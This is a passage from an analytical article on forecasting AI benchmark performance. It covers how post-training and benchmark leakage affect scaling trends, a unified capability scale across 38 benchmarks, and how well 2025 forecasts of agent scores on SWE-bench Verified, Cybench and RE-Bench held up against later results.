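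| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Stable | Small |

The boundary moved on the two tests where post-training helps most. This would happen if developers were getting better at post-training while base models improved little for a given amount of compute. On MMLU-Pro, base models were already close to the boundary, so post-training could add little.

The team's own tests of models released between April 2024 and March 2026 gave much the same result over a longer period. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. On competition mathematics, however, several new models exceeded the boundary, mostly at the high end of the compute range.

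A separate fit that uses parameters instead of compute shows a larger rise. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise is because developers now pretrain models of that size on far more text. Even so, an early forecast for small models would have been badly wrong on mathematics.

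Zhang's team also reports that a larger base model often scores lower than a smaller one, while the post-trained boundary rises consistently with compute. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts its raw score. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the boundary, because a percentile over many models is bound to be smoother than individual models' scores.

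### When the test itself wears out

Zhang's team repeated the analysis on the Open LLM Leaderboard's first set of benchmarks, which the leaderboard replaced in 2024. Scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first two periods. By the third, scores had stopped improving on all the benchmarks, and more compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU. The team suspects that the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the last period alone might have concluded that compute no longer mattered for the school mathematics in GSM8K.

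The results for the strongest closed models also depend on the test. Among those with known or estimated compute, scores on a difficult subset of GPQA rose clearly with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME contest showed no clear rise, although smaller open models had shown one on MATH. The sample was small, and differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of compute.

Leakage is hard to prove from scores, but it can be tested for when the date a contest's questions became public is known. The AIME 2025 questions became public in February 2025. If later models had trained on them, they should do better on AIME 2025 than their scores on an older set of competition problems would predict. Zhang's team found a shift in that direction across 90 comparable models, but chance could explain it (p = 0.15). The result is weak evidence either way, because so small a sample could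 easily miss moderate leakage.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Because benchmarks wear out, a forecast that covers several years has to connect old tests to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They described every score with one formula:

score = σ(α_b·(C_m - D_b))

In this formula, C_m is the capability of model m (not its compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

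To fix the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, the pronoun test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, compared with the 87.5% OpenAI reported. The fit is looser on some other tests, where a single capability number cannot capture how models specialise. On SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, it underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a test with images, the errors for the two developers' models were reversed.

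Although the formula uses neither dates nor compute, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Its effect on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. If the best model scores 50% today, a gain of 0.55 units would raise the top score to 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and to 90% on one with a slope of 4.

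Ho and colleagues checked the trend by fitting it only to models released before September 2024. They chose that date to make the test hard, because it came just before the first reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models. The extended line came fairly close to the following year's best models, falling slightly below them.

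A search for a change in the trend put it at April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The first reasoning models came out some months later, so they can't fully explain the acceleration. The change also may not be real, because the same search falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

The same data show why a forecast based on compute alone goes out of date. Within the Llama families, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) with no increase in compute. A compute curve fitted to one year's models could therefore overestimate the compute needed for a given capability by most of an order of magnitude a year later. Epoch AI now regularly updates an index built on this method. Its *Impact Report 2025* describes the index as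 a more stable measure than any single benchmark.

### Forecasts for software agents

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published dated forecasts of agent performance, which other researchers can now check. They first back-tested six methods on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. Each method used either training compute or release date as its input. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a capability score like Ruan's or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for models that were the best of their time or compute level.

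| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Capability score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, but only for the best models. When the team predicted the scores of all 38 models directly, date was the worst of the four measures, because developers also release many small models at any given time. The differences in the table are also uncertain, because few models count as the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

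To forecast agents' benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Arena rating, which, unlike compute, were available for nearly every leading model. They made two sets of forecasts. One assumed a simple set-up, in which the model has a command line, Python and a file editor and gets 50 messages to finish. The other assumed the best published set-up, often with several attempts or prompts written for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62.2% in the best one.

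Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of those scores from 421 survey respondents. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1.

| Test | Best score before 2025 forecasts | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Median survey forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
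|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best set-up was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. Pimpale's team had noted that few people had yet tried to get high scores on Cybench, so a curve fitted to the existing results would not account for any later effort. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low. Its central estimate for when a model would reach the expert's level was December 2026, but a model passed that level a year earlier, though the result covers only five of the seven tasks. The actual date was still inside the forecast's 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

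On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for simple set-ups was far too low. The forecast for January 2026 was 54%, but in February the best score on a leaderboard that gives every model just a command line was 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The team had warned that its method ignored reasoning models. These models handle much of the work, such as planning and checking, that elaborate set-ups used to do, so they can use a lot of compute even in a simple set-up. The gap between simple and best set-ups had been 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by early 2026 the leading scores of the two kinds were only about 4 points apart.

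Later results show the same pattern. With the best set-up, Pimpale's team expected a score of 90% around March 2026. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced that month, so the forecast was right to within about a month. With a simple set-up, the team expected that score in January 2028. But Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with a basic agent program by 1 September 2026, so that forecast was at least 16 months too late.

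Scores this high are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls the benchmark flawed and estimates that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors. A model that passes 97% must be passing some of the faulty tasks, perhaps because it guesses what the tests expect or has seen the published fixes. Scores also depend on the testing program. The same models scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its program in February 2026 and raised the limits on text. A forecast error of 6 points is therefore not clearly larger than the uncertainty in the score itself.

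### What forecasts of the leading models now rest on

Pimpale's team could not use compute for its agent forecasts because of gaps in the data, and the data are still incomplete. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public data on 62 selected models up to August 2026. Training compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those released in 2026, but were available for all 35 models with downloadable weights.

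Costa wanted to relate compute to METR's time horizon, one of the main measures of agents' ability. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Only seven of the 62 models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. None of the models with downloadable weights had a time horizon, so Costa could not use the models with the best compute data. The sample includes many of the most important models but is not complete.

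GPT-3's eight models shared one recipe, and their results formed a smooth line. Seven points can also form one, but these seven models differ in their data, methods and post-training as well as in compute. The missing estimates are also mostly for recent closed models, so a curve fitted to the rest describes older or open models.

METR revised its set of tasks, and seven models have results on both versions. Costa found that a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this could make progress look faster than it was. The estimate is rough because so few models are shared, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31. METR's current task set also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so an error in those tasks would affect most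 of the evidence.

Forecasts for the leading models therefore now rely mostly on release dates and earlier scores. A trend over time combines the effects of growth in compute, better algorithms, post-training and spending, and it can be accurate while all of these continue. But a developer cannot use it to predict how much ten times the compute would improve scores, or to anticipate when one of these factors will slow down or speed up.

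A model's score can depend on when the questions were written. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated questions, on subjects such as news, patents and medical papers, and tried to predict each model's score on the next period's questions. Using only the model's score from the latest period, instead of its average over all earlier periods, cut the average error by about a third for yearly periods and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems sorted by month, it cut the error by 45%.

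These models did not change between periods, so the study provides no direct evidence about larger or later models. But its results suggest that a trend measured on a fixed set of old questions may not hold for new questions of the same kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less accurate on more recent questions in a test of scientific citations, but more accurate on more recent questions about the news.

The latest score is also a useful baseline for the agent forecasts, because a trend is worth fitting only if it predicts better than assuming no change. On Cybench, assuming no change during 2025 would have missed by 47 points, while the forecast with the best set-up missed by 16. On RE-Bench, the errors were 0.52 for no change and 0.40 for the forecast. The trend added little on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. Assuming no change would have missed by 9 points there,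 and the forecast missed by 6.
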